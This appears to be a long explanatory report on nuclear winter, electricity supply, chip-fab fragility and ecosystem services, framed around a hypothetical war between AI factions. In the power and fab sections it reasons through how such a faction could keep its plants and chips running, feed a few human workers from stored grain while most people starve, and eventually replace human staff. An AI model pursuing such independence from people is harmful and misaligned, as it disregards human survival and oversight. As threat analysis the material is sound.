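| Ashfall followed by light rain | Power lines may fail | Sore eyes and a cough | Little harm |
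| Thick wildfire smoke for two weeks | Filters clog | Some old or ill people die | Little harm |
| Smoke inside a burning building | Soot and acid damage | Dies within minutes | Needs a separate air supply |

Weak sulphur gas or wet ash would harm machines more than a person wearing a mask. Wildfire smoke would also do more harm to a data centre cooled by outdoor air, unless someone kept changing the filters. A computer left in a burning building might still work after cleaning, but a person there without an air supply would die.

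Fires at refineries or in cities during a war could expose machines over a wide area to soot and sulphur gases. An AI faction that had prepared could protect its data halls cheaply, but power lines would be harder to protect because they run for hundreds of kilometres in the open. After the Ruapehu eruption in 1995, four crews of four people cleaned 18 towers by hand, with the power off. A faction without human crews would need robots for this work.

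## What would happen to food and to electricity if sunlight failed?

In the worst nuclear winter that researchers have modelled, production of the world's main crops falls by about 90 per cent. The same weather would cut today's electricity supply by only about a fifth, if people kept delivering fuel and running the power stations. Food would suffer more because nearly all of it depends on recent sunlight, while most electricity comes from fuel extracted from the ground. The world stores only about six months' worth of food.

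### From burning cities to lost harvests

Nuclear winter means the years of cold and dim light that could follow a nuclear war. It would develop in stages.

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. If enough fires merge, they form a firestorm, and the hot air rises in a single column.
2. The column carries soot upwards. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but there is almost no rain in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up.
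3. Soot in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so it rises further. Winds spread it around the world, and it stays up for years.
4. Less sunlight reaches the ground. The land cools within weeks and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls.
5. Crops grow slowly in the cold and dim light, and frost kills many of them before they ripen.

Crops ripen only after they have received enough warmth, which farmers measure in degree days. Each day adds the number of degrees by which its average temperature exceeds a minimum, about 10 °C for maize. A maize variety that needs 1,400 degree days ripens in 140 days at 20 °C. If the season is 2 °C cooler, the crop needs 175 days, and autumn frost may kill it first. If the season is 10 °C cooler, it never ripens.

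Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot. The smallest nuclear war that researchers usually model would produce 250 times as much.

### The famine estimates

A team led by researchers at Rutgers University in the United States published the best-known famine estimates in 2022. They used a climate model to simulate six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, then used the results in a crop model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and in a model of sea fishing. They assumed that other crops suffered the average loss of those four, that countries stopped trading food, and that people ate all stored food in the first year.

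In the smallest case, farmland cooled by up to 1.5 °C and the four crops produced 7 per cent fewer calories, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest case, farmland cooled by up to 14.8 °C and received roughly 70 per cent less sunlight. The world as a whole was about 5 °C colder than now during the last ice age.

The table shows the second year after each war, assuming people ate half of the edible crops they now feed to animals.

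| Soot (million tonnes) | Countries at war | Killed directly (millions) | Change in world food calories | People without food (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan | 27 | +14% | 255 |
| 16 | India and Pakistan | 52 | −6% | 926 |
| 27 | India and Pakistan | 97 | −17% | 1,426 |
| 37 | India and Pakistan | 127 | −28% | 2,081 |
| 47 | India and Pakistan | 164 | −37% | 2,512 |
| 150 | The United States, its allies and Russia | 360 | −77% | 5,341 |

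The last column shows the number of people who would starve if each country gave the rest of its people just enough food to live on, 1,911 kilocalories a day. The team used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, about 80 per cent of whom would starve after the largest war.

In the first row, 255 million people have no food, even though the world has more than before the war, because the team assumed that trade would stop. It also calculated that if trade stopped without any war or cooling, about 5 per cent of the world's people, or some 350 million, would go without food. But it found that even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could feed everyone if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally between countries. The number of deaths therefore depends on politics as well as soot, except in the case with the most soot, where there is far too little food to share.

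The estimates also leave out factors that would change the total. Farmers could switch to hardier crops, and the war itself would leave fewer people to feed, but fallout, the loss of fertiliser and fuel, and the extra ultraviolet light reaching crops through a damaged ozone layer would make food scarcer.

Later crop studies have found similar losses. In 2025 a team at Pennsylvania State University modelled maize at more than 38,000 places and found that the largest nuclear wars would cut the harvest by about 80 per cent. Ultraviolet damage could raise the loss to 87 per cent.

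### How much soot would rise?

Nobody has measured how much soot a burning modern city would send into the stratosphere. *Extinction of the human species*, a review, contrasts the Rutgers estimates with those of Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and milder effects. Reisner's group, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated a fire in an American suburb and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. The Rutgers team and others replied that a suburb contains too little fuel to represent a dense city. In 2020 researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that both sides could be right, because how high the smoke rose depended strongly on the amount of fuel per square metre.

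Past fires don't show whether smoke from a firestorm would block sunlight for long. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and some scientists expected the smoke to cool much of Asia. The smoke mostly stayed below about 6 kilometres, and rain soon washed it out. But the wells burned as hundreds of separate fires, which could not form a firestorm.

The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), contains no modelling of its own and no estimate of deaths. It finds that the largest uncertainties are in the fires and their smoke, and in how people would respond. Little is known about what fraction of a modern city would burn, how high the smoke would rise, or how much of it rain would remove. The largest war it considers involves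 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 used in the case with 150 million tonnes of soot. The report recommends that different groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results.

The dispute over soot matters less for the largest war than for a regional one. If only a tenth of the largest war's soot rose high enough, the world would still be close to the 16-million-tonne case, in which more than 900 million people had no food once trade had stopped. A regional war that produced a tenth of the expected soot would have little effect on harvests.

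### Power stations under a dark sky

*The Impact of Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios on Renewable Energy Production* (Varne, Blouin and colleagues, 2024) calculated how 150 million tonnes of soot would affect solar and wind power. It used a climate model's sunlight and wind speeds at existing solar and wind farms, and compared them with a normal year. In the first full year, solar output fell by 74 per cent and wind output by 41 per cent. Because the power in wind rises with the cube of its speed, winds only 16 per cent slower would cut output that much. Recovery took more than ten years.

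The next table adds the other main sources and gives each one's share of world electricity in 2024. The rest comes mainly from oil, plant material and underground heat.

| Source | Share | Effect of dimming, cold and drought | What it needs to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 35% | Little, though heaps of coal can freeze | About 9,500 tonnes of coal a day for 1 gigawatt |
| Gas | 22% | Little, though wells and pipelines can freeze | A constant flow of gas |
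| Hydro | 14% | Falls with river flow, and ice can block intakes | Rain or melting snow, and few staff |
| Nuclear | 9% | Little, though ice can block cooling water | Hundreds of staff, and new fuel every 18 to 24 months |
| Wind | 8% | Falls by 41 per cent, and more if ice forms on the blades | Technicians and spare parts |
| Solar | 7% | Falls by 74 per cent, and more under snow | Few staff |

Drought can do a great deal of damage to hydropower. In 2023 unusually low rainfall cut output by more than half in Sudan and Namibia, according to Global Issues' *Can renewable energy survive climate change?* (2025). In the case with 150 million tonnes of soot, rainfall over farmland would drop by about 68 per cent. If hydropower fell by as much, the total loss of electricity would be:

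0.07 × 74 + 0.08 × 41 + 0.14 × 68 ≈ 18 per cent

If every dam stopped, the loss of electricity would be about 22 per cent, provided that the coal, gas and nuclear plants were undamaged and still had fuel. The loss would be greater in the countries at war, where bombs would destroy many plants and power lines. The estimate is more realistic for countries that stayed out of the war, or after a huge volcanic eruption that dimmed the sun.

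Regions would also differ widely from the average. Varne and colleagues found that solar farms in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics would keep at most 20 per cent of their output, while those in the tropics would keep about 45 per cent. Wind power would do better in the north than in the tropics. A data centre in Virginia or northern China that ran mainly on solar panels would lose nearly all its power. Its batteries would help little, because operators size them to last hours, not years.

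A future grid that ran almost entirely on wind and sunlight would do much worse than today's. Varne and colleagues calculated that it would lose 59 per cent of its output. The remaining 153 exajoules a year would be slightly less than the world now uses for food, water, heating and cooling.

### Fuel, staff and a stable grid

Cold can stop power stations that don't depend on sunlight. In February 2021, freezing weather in Texas shut down gas wells, pipelines and power plants, making nearly half of the state's generating capacity unavailable. The whole grid came within about five minutes of collapsing, and operators cut off millions of homes to prevent it. Plants in colder places keep running through winter because their owners insulate and heat the equipment, but adding this protection everywhere would take time.

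A coal plant usually has enough coal on site for weeks or a few months. It burns 9,500 tonnes a day, roughly one long trainload, and the mines, trains and ports that supply it need diesel and workers. A gas plant typically stores no gas, so it stops soon after the pipeline does. A nuclear reactor can run for more than a year on the fuel already inside it, but it needs a working grid to take its power, and its diesel generators need fuel if the grid fails.

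A grid must match supply to demand from second to second. When supply drops, the heavy turbines in coal, gas, nuclear and hydro plants keep spinning for a while, which gives operators time to react. Solar panels have no such momentum, so losing them would not make the grid less steady if enough turbines were running.

Soot would take days to weeks to spread, which would also give grid operators enough time to plan. European operators maintained the power supply through the solar eclipse of March 2015, one of the largest swings in power production they had faced, according to the World Resources Institute's *Solar Eclipse in Europe Shows Grid Operators Can Be Successful with Renewables*. But an eclipse ends within hours, and operators could make up for the lost solar power with plants that already had fuel.

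The cold would make data centres slightly easier to cool. Soot in the stratosphere would not clog their filters the way smoke at ground level does.

### Why people cannot live on a data centre's power

A person who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day takes in 8.8 megajoules, an average of about 100 watts. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt therefore uses as much energy as ten million people get from food.

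Turning electricity into food wastes most of it, though. Lamps convert only about half of the electricity into light, plants store only a few per cent of that light, and people eat only part of the plant. Varne and colleagues put the overall efficiency at 0.4 per cent for vegetables grown under lamps. At that efficiency, feeding one person would take 25 kilowatts, so the data centre's electricity would feed 40,000 people instead of ten million. Feeding eight billion people would take about 200 terawatts, nearly 60 times what the world generates.

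If sunlight failed, computers could still run on electricity from coal or uranium, but people would struggle to grow food, because photosynthesis works only within a narrow range of light and warmth.

An AI faction that still needed human workers could feed them from stored grain, which would take far less electricity than growing food under lamps. Suppose that 10,000 people kept a 1-gigawatt coal plant and its mines running. Growing their food under lamps would take 250 megawatts, a quarter of the plant's output. Each person needs only about 0.6 kilograms of dry grain a day for energy, so a five-year supply for all of them would weigh about 11,000 tonnes, little more than the coal the plant burns in a day. The faction could therefore keep its plant running and its workers alive through a famine that killed most other people.

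### Food that needs less sunlight

Some researchers argue that most people could survive even the largest nuclear winter. Many of them work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit organisation that studies "resilient foods", meaning foods that people could still produce in large amounts after such a disaster. They include:

- potatoes, wheat, barley and other hardy crops, which farmers would plant in the tropics, where the ground would often stay free of frost;
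- crops in simple greenhouses of wood and plastic sheet;
- seaweed, which grows quickly in cool water;
- sugar made from wood and straw in converted paper mills;
- protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

The industrial foods take much less energy to produce than crops grown under lamps. The table shows the power needed to feed one person on each food alone, calculated from the figures in Varne and colleagues.

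| Food | Power for each person fed |
|---|---|
| Vegetables under lamps | 25,000 watts of electricity |
| Protein from natural gas | About 650 watts of gas, plus some electricity |
| Seaweed | About 430 watts, mostly to dry it |
| Mushrooms | About 210 watts of electricity, plus straw or wood |

No one could live on any one of these foods alone. Someone eating only fresh mushrooms, for example, would need nearly 7 kilograms a day. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* therefore looks for balanced diets that combine several.

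*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) tests these ideas in a model of the case with 150 million tonnes of soot. It calculates that if countries stopped trading food and changed nothing else, 15 per cent of the world's people could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month, which is close to the Rutgers team's result. The next table adds one group of measures at a time.

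| Measures | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and animal feed and biofuel crops go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Also ration stored food and feed people before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also produce resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

The first two rows need no new technology. Animals now eat more than a third of the calories in the world's crops, and even chickens, which are among the most efficient, eat about 8 calories for each one they return as food. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if all crops went to people, they could feed an extra four billion in a normal year. Some countries would have plenty to spare. In the worst case, Argentina could not feed its own people if it kept using crops for meat and fuel as it does now, but could feed almost four times its population if it stopped.

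### What the hopeful figures assume

Rivers and colleagues describe their result as a best case. They assume that banks and currencies still work, that governments can enforce rationing, and that countries have already spent $30 million to $300 million on preparation. They leave out deaths from continued fighting, the loss of fertiliser imports and of solar and wind power, and frozen water pipes. Their plan also needs 190 million hectares of greenhouses, while the world had about 1.3 million in 2019. Farmers would have to grow unfamiliar crops from seed that hungry people might prefer to eat. Research on these foods has so far been mainly modelling, according to the forum post *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*.

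Trade is perhaps the weakest assumption, because governments have restricted food exports in much smaller crises. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled world trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice as a network. They found that the soot from a major war between India and Pakistan would cause many countries to lose 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports, simply because exporting countries would have less to sell.

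Some countries might be able to feed themselves. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* considers the case of New Zealand cut off from all trade. The country's current harvest of frost-resistant crops would not feed everyone, but García Martínez and colleagues report that a larger planted area would.

Farming also depends on industry. García Martínez and colleagues cite estimates that without artificial fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, yields would fall by 35 per cent for rice, 37 per cent for wheat, 41 per cent for soybeans and 48 per cent for maize. A war between AI factions that wrecked fuel supplies and fertiliser plants could cause famine even if sunlight were normal, although the loss of fuel would also shut down many of the factions' own power stations.

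If industry survived, people and data centres could compete for the same fuel. Feeding everyone on protein made from natural gas would take about as much gas as the world now burns. A 1-gigawatt gas power station uses enough gas to feed nearly three million people this way, if the factories to make the protein existed.

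## Could machine industry replace its own chips after a disaster?

Machine industry probably could not replace its own chips for several years, and perhaps never if the disaster killed the people who run the factories. A finished chip can survive dust and heat that would ruin it during production. In 2019 a 13-minute power cut in Japan reduced one company's quarterly supply of flash memory by about half. In 2021 a fire that damaged 23 machines kept another Japanese factory below full output for 97 days. Both factories recovered with help from suppliers that the accidents had not affected.

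### What a fab needs

A fab, or chip factory, builds circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Each wafer goes through up to 1,000 steps over several months, according to an analyst quoted in Business Today's *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop*. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one wafer in 1,000, only 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) would come out intact, compared with 90 per cent if each step ruined one in 10,000.

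Keeping the risk that low takes very unusual conditions:

- *Clean air.* Ordinary city air contains about 35 million particles larger than half a micrometre in each cubic metre. A common clean-room standard allows 3,520, about 10,000 times fewer. The sealed boxes that carry wafers between machines contain fewer still.
- *Steady temperature.* If a 300-millimetre wafer warmed by 1 °C, it would expand enough to move its edge by about 390 nanometres, but the layers of an advanced chip have to line up to within 2 or 3. Machines can correct for even expansion much better than for uneven expansion, so the most precise ones hold the wafer's temperature steady to hundredths of a degree or better.
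- *Stillness.* Vibration blurs the patterns, so the machines that print them stand on special supports that absorb it.
- *Pure water.* A large fab can use tens of thousands of tonnes a day to rinse wafers, with impurities of only a few parts per trillion.
- *Power.* TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, three of the largest chipmakers, use about 67 terawatt-hours of electricity a year between them, according to Expansión's *El precio eléctrico de la IA* (2026). That is an average of 7.6 gigawatts.
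- *Rare gases.* Fabs use helium to cool wafers and find leaks, and neon in many of their lasers.

### What small disturbances have cost

The Texas freeze of February 2021 stopped several fabs in Austin. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker with two fabs there, normally takes a week to idle one safely and two more to restart it, but this time it had only hours to shut them down. About 20 people stayed at each fab day and night to keep the chemicals and gases safe. Water pipes burst in the cold, and workers had to cut a hole in the roof and use a crane to replace damaged air-handling units. They also had to test nearly 1,000 machines in each fab, and were still checking safety systems a month after the shutdown.

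Samsung had advance warning of the power cut at its Austin fab during a Texas storm but still lost about four weeks of production, according to ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*. Data centres in Texas kept running through the same storm, Data Center Dynamics reported, while NXP's generators could only keep its idle fabs safe.

Very short power cuts also do great damage, because stopping a step halfway often ruins the wafer. A 13-minute cut in 2019 hit fabs at Yokkaichi that Western Digital shared with Toshiba Memory. Western Digital (2019) expected to lose about 6 exabytes of flash memory, or 6 million terabytes. More than six weeks later, nearly all the machines were working again, according to Shilov (2019), in *Western Digital*.

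In 2021, a fire started in a plating machine at a Renesas chip fab in Naka, Japan. It burned about 5 per cent of the clean-room floor on one storey (Renesas, *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire*, 2021), but production stopped throughout the building. The fab restarted after four weeks at just under 10 per cent capacity. Renesas expected to reach full capacity by the end of May (*UPDATE 6*, 2021), but it needed new machines from outside suppliers and did not reach it until 24 June (*UPDATE 10*, 2021).

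Earthquakes can ruin wafers without damaging the building. After the January 2025 earthquake, TSMC (2025) found no structural damage and had normal power and water, but it had to scrap wafers. Taiwanese newspapers put the loss at one site at more than 30,000 wafers, according to the market research company TrendForce, but TSMC did not confirm that number. The April 2024 earthquake was stronger but cost less, probably because it struck further from the fabs. Chipmakers reportedly had about 70 per cent of the affected machines working within 10 hours.

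The most recent accident was an explosion at an Intel fab in Israel in October 2026, which killed two people. Intel has other fabs that use similar processes, but Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* (2026) reports that these fabs could not fully make up for the lost output.

| Fab and date | Disturbance | Recovery | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, June 2019 | 13-minute power cut | Over six weeks | $315–339 million for Western Digital | Shilov |
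| Samsung, Austin, February 2021 | Loss of power and water | About a month | $270–360 million | Data Center Dynamics |
| Renesas, Naka, March 2021 | Fire | 97 days | 17 billion yen (about $155 million) a month | Renesas |
| TSMC, April 2024 | Earthquake | Most machines within a day | NT$3 billion (about $92 million) | TSMC |
| TSMC, January 2025 | Earthquake | Not given | NT$5.3 billion (about $161 million) | TSMC |
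| Intel, Israel, October 2026 | Explosion | Two weeks to restart | About $600 million in lost sales | Tom's Hardware |

The companies calculated these costs in different ways, so the table shows only their rough size.

### The supply chain for one AI chip

Even an undamaged fab depends on suppliers around the world, some of which have few or no competitors. The table lists several that contribute to an advanced AI chip. The shares for TSMC and SK Hynix are the bank UBS's estimates for 2025, as reported by Expansión.

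| Item | Main supplier |
|---|---|
| Pure quartz for the crucibles in which makers melt silicon | Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of it |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan, about half |
| Lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light | ASML of the Netherlands, all |
| Contract chip manufacturing | TSMC, about 70 per cent |
| High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor | SK Hynix, about 56 per cent by revenue |
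| Insulating film inside the chip's package | Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, nearly all |

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits with light. ASML's most advanced ones produce extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at about 50,000 drops of molten tin a second. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes. The tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so engineers have to clean or replace it. ASML employs thousands of service engineers, many of them stationed near customers' fabs.

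In October 2022, new American export rules led the equipment makers Lam Research and KLA to withdraw engineers from YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker. YMTC kept producing chips, though it reportedly delayed its expansion. A fab can therefore keep running without some outside engineers, but YMTC still had its own staff and could buy from other suppliers.

Smaller suppliers matter too. In November 2026 an explosion at a Panasonic plant in Taiwan killed two people and burned about a third of the site. The plant made about 4 per cent of the world's high-end laminate, which is used in circuit boards for AI servers. Repairing the lines and getting customers to approve the product again may take months, according to *Уничтоженный взрывами завод Panasonic ставит под угрозу стабильные поставки серверов* (2026).

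### Two gas shortages that fabs survived

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine supplied roughly half of the neon pure enough for chipmaking, and its two main producers stopped work. Prices rose severalfold. Chipmakers drew on their stocks, found other sellers and recycled neon, and no major fab is known to have closed for lack of it. Jacobs writes in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply* that the shortage led South Korea to develop its own neon production.

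The helium shortage of 2026 was a harder test. Iranian attacks stopped production in Qatar, which supplied about 30 per cent of the world's helium, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked shipments. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its rare gases from Qatar in 2025. Helium carries heat away from wafers better than other gases, and Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) found no affordable substitute.

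By late March the shortage was affecting production at VAT, a Swiss maker of parts for chip machines (Reuters, *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say*, 2026). But the large chipmakers kept producing. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, explain that these companies could outbid almost everyone else and that storage caverns held more than a year's supply for them. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, so the 70 per cent of supply that remained was nearly three times what they needed. The American share of Taiwan's helium and similar gases rose from under 4 per cent in 2025 to almost 60 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to United Daily News.

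In November, one American fab, Polar Semiconductor, reported that a supplier was rationing its helium, but a chemist interviewed by Marketplace had not heard of any plants closing.

Ships, banks and most other suppliers kept working during both shortages, but a war between AI factions might disrupt them too. Helium is a by-product of natural gas production, so damage to gas fields would cut the supply of helium as well as gas.

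### How much fabs still need people

Overhead vehicles already carry wafers around modern fabs, and people seldom touch the wafers. A labour dispute at Samsung gave a rare indication of how much production still depends on staff, when tens of thousands of workers attended a rally on 23 April 2026. The union said that during the following night shift output fell by 18 per cent on the memory lines and 58 per cent on the lines that make chips for other companies. 24 Канал's *Компанія Samsung втратила 58% виробництва чипів за один день* attributes the difference to greater automation on the memory lines.

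The union had an interest in reporting large numbers, and Samsung did not comment, according to Rambler's *Забастовка в Южной Корее ударила по производству чипов Samsung*. If the other two shifts ran normally, the day's output would have fallen by only about 6 and 19 per cent. But one night shows little about a month without staff, when machines would drift out of adjustment and break down. Samsung began cutting the number of new wafers a week before an 18-day strike planned for May, because a clean stop takes that long (Tech Times' *Samsung's 50,000-Worker Walkout Begins May 21* (2026)). The two sides settled before the strike began.

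"Lights-out" factories run without people for a time. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time. People still design the work, supply the parts and repair the line. Samsung reportedly wants its chip factories to run without human workers by 2030, but no large chip factory is known to do so yet.

General-purpose robots have done much simpler jobs than replacing NXP's air-handling units, which meant diagnosing unfamiliar damage, cutting open a roof and guiding heavy loads through the gap. In 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over about 1,250 hours. This was real production work, but the robots repeated one task in a prepared place, much as the crane at Fukushima does.

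Robots have fetched tape cartridges in data centres for decades. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere have built prototypes that handle network cables, but technicians still do most repairs.

### If the fabs stopped

If no fab could restart, an AI faction would have only the chips it already owned. At the high estimate of 9 per cent failing each year, 39 per cent would still work after ten years. Chips that tolerated heat or fallout could fail more slowly, but the faction could not replace those that failed.

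The number of replacements would be small. A faction with 100,000 AI chips would lose about 9,000 a year at that rate. A wafer has room for about 60 large processors, and if half of them worked, the faction would need 300 wafers a year. Memory for the processors might take another 1,000 wafers. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month gets through 1,300 in two days.

Making a few hundred wafers takes nearly the same chain of machines and materials as making a few hundred thousand. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took more than three and a half years to go from the start of construction to volume production, even though its suppliers were intact and experienced engineers came from Taiwan. Rebuilding the suppliers as well would take longer, and nobody has ever had to do it.

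The machines that make chips contain chips, and so do the robots that would repair those machines. Computing, repair and rebuilding would all have to draw on the same shrinking stock of chips.

### Ways to gain time

To replace 9,000 chips a year for 20 years, the faction would need a stockpile of 180,000 spares, which would cost $5.4 billion at $30,000 each. Chips kept dry and sealed hardly age on a shelf, but batteries and some power supply parts deteriorate.

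The materials a fab consumes are harder to store. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern, usually keeps for only months to about a year. Stored helium leaks at 0.1 to 1 per cent a month, according to an industry consultant quoted in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. At those rates, 30 to 89 per cent would remain after ten years.

Many pumps, motors and power supplies need only simple controllers, which older fabs can make without extreme ultraviolet light. Older fabs also recover faster. One consultant told Business Today that after a seven-day strike, a fab making 28-nanometre chips, a type introduced around 2011, might need two weeks to return to full production, while a fab making much newer 3-nanometre chips might need four to six.

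Old processes can also make AI chips, but those chips use more electricity for the same work. Google built its first TPU on a 28-nanometre process. About 22 of these TPUs would match the rated speed of one Nvidia H100 on simple 8-bit arithmetic, using a little over twice the power. But memory speed often limits large AI models, and matching the H100's would take about 100 TPUs and ten times the power. The older lithography machines also need neon.

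Japanese researchers have developed Minimal Fab, a set of machines 30 centimetres wide that process tiny wafers in sealed carriers, so they don't need a cleanroom. It can make circuits about as fine as those of the early 1990s, which is enough for a basic controller but not for a useful AI processor.

Rock would keep fallout out of an underground fab and steady its temperature, but the fab would still need power, water, cooling and regular deliveries. Spreading production over several sites protects against a local disaster if the sites can make the same chips. Renesas found that other plants could eventually make almost all the products it was able to outsource. Intel had more trouble, partly because demand for its chips was so high. A faction could reduce demand by giving up chips for phones and cars.

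Chip production would no longer need human staff if robots could service lithography machines, repair a frozen fab, and maintain the mines and suppliers. Until then, a faction that wanted new chips would have to keep skilled people alive. The six companies named in the supply table employ more than 200,000 people, though many of them don't work on chips. Feeding 200,000 people from stored grain would take about 44,000 tonnes a year.

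## Does machine industry need a living biosphere?

Machine industry needs very little from living nature. Most of its inputs are ores, fuels, sunlight and water, and natural rubber is the only important biological input that is hard to replace. But people depend on crops, soil, clean rivers and a stable climate, so industry depends on them too as long as people run the factories.

### What people take from living nature

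Ecosystem services are the benefits people get from living nature, such as food and clean water. Food is the largest. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or 0.2 hectares per person.

Many crops also rely on insects or other animals to carry their pollen. In 2007 a team led by the ecologist Alexandra-Maria Klein found that 87 of the 115 leading food crops yield more when animals pollinate them. These crops supply about 35 per cent of the world's harvest by weight, but most would still produce something without pollinators. Wheat, rice and maize don't need them at all. Later estimates suggest that the world's harvest would fall by 5 to 8 per cent without pollinators.

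Losing all pollinators would mostly reduce harvests of fruit, vegetables and nuts. Harvard researchers estimated in 2015 that this would cause about 1.4 million extra deaths a year, mainly from heart disease and other illnesses linked to poor diets. That would be a terrible loss, raising the number of deaths worldwide by 2 or 3 per cent, but it would not threaten humanity with extinction.

Fish and other seafood provide about 15 per cent of the animal protein people eat, and more than half in a few countries, such as Bangladesh and Cambodia. Coral reefs support many tropical fisheries. Between January 2023 and September 2025, about 84 per cent of the world's reef area became hot enough for corals to bleach, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*.

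Soil fails much more slowly. Ploughed fields commonly lose about 1 millimetre a year to wind and water, while new soil forms at perhaps a tenth of that rate. At a net loss of 0.9 millimetres a year, a field with 300 millimetres of topsoil would lose it all in about 330 years, though its yields would fall long before then.

Living things also slow climate warming. Plants and soils on land absorb nearly 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, over a quarter of what people emit. If they stopped, carbon dioxide in the air would rise by about 4 parts per million a year instead of 2.5. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* reports that scientists now wonder whether their models overestimate how well this absorption will hold up in heat, drought and fire.

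### How fast people would die

Dirty water can kill people much sooner than a failed harvest can. Cholera, which spreads through water contaminated with sewage, can kill an untreated person within hours. It reached a river in Haiti in October 2010 and killed more than 4,000 people in the first five months.

The loss of a single group of animals can also spread disease. In the 1990s a cattle painkiller poisoned most of India's vultures, which had eaten dead livestock. Carcasses then rotted in fields and rivers, and stray dogs, which carry rabies, multiplied. The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimated in 2024 that the loss of the vultures caused about 500,000 extra human deaths between 2000 and 2005. They compared districts that had suited vultures with districts that had not, so other differences between the districts could have affected the estimate.

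| What fails | When many people would start to die | Direct effect on machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of drinking water | Days | Fabs and some cooling systems stop |
| Cleanliness of drinking water | Days to weeks | Little, because plants already treat their water |
| Harvests worldwide | Months, as stored food runs out | None |
| Fisheries | Months to years, in countries that rely on them | None |
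| Pollinators | Years | None |
| Soil | Decades to centuries | Reservoirs fill with silt |
| Absorption of carbon dioxide | Decades, mostly through heat and lost harvests | Cooling becomes harder |

These times assume that nobody finds a substitute. Chlorine or boiling makes dirty water safe at very little cost, so when people die from it, a war or disaster has usually also cut off fuel, chemicals or medical care.

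### Planetary boundaries

The best-known attempt to measure damage to the whole planet is a list of nine planetary boundaries, which scientists first proposed in 2009. Each is a limit on one kind of change from the stable conditions of the past 11,700 years, when people developed farming. For example, the limit for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, and the air now contains more than 425.

*Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found that people had crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. Down To Earth lists them by severity.

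| Zone | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change, loss of species and natural plant growth, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, synthetic chemicals and materials |
| Increasing risk | Loss of forest, changes to fresh water, ocean acidification |
| Safe | Damage to the ozone layer, particles in the air |

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, in *Planetary Health Check* (2026), calls the planetary boundaries "scientifically defined guardrails" and warns of irreversible damage beyond them. Several researchers have objected to the idea, which this wording can suggest, that the planet would change suddenly once people crossed a boundary.

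In 2012 the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, argued that six of the nine planetary boundaries, including those for land use, nitrogen and fresh water, had no global tipping point. A river that runs dry in one country doesn't make rivers elsewhere run dry. In 2018 the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued that a limit could mislead governments into thinking that damage below it was harmless. In 2020 a team led by the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand looked for thresholds in more than 4,600 measurements of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming and extra nutrients. They rarely found any, and the damage mostly grew steadily as the pressure increased, although thresholds may be hard to detect in such varied data.

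Supporters of the framework reply that they place each boundary where risk starts to rise, well before any tipping point. NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* explains that crossing a boundary does not necessarily mean immediate catastrophe.

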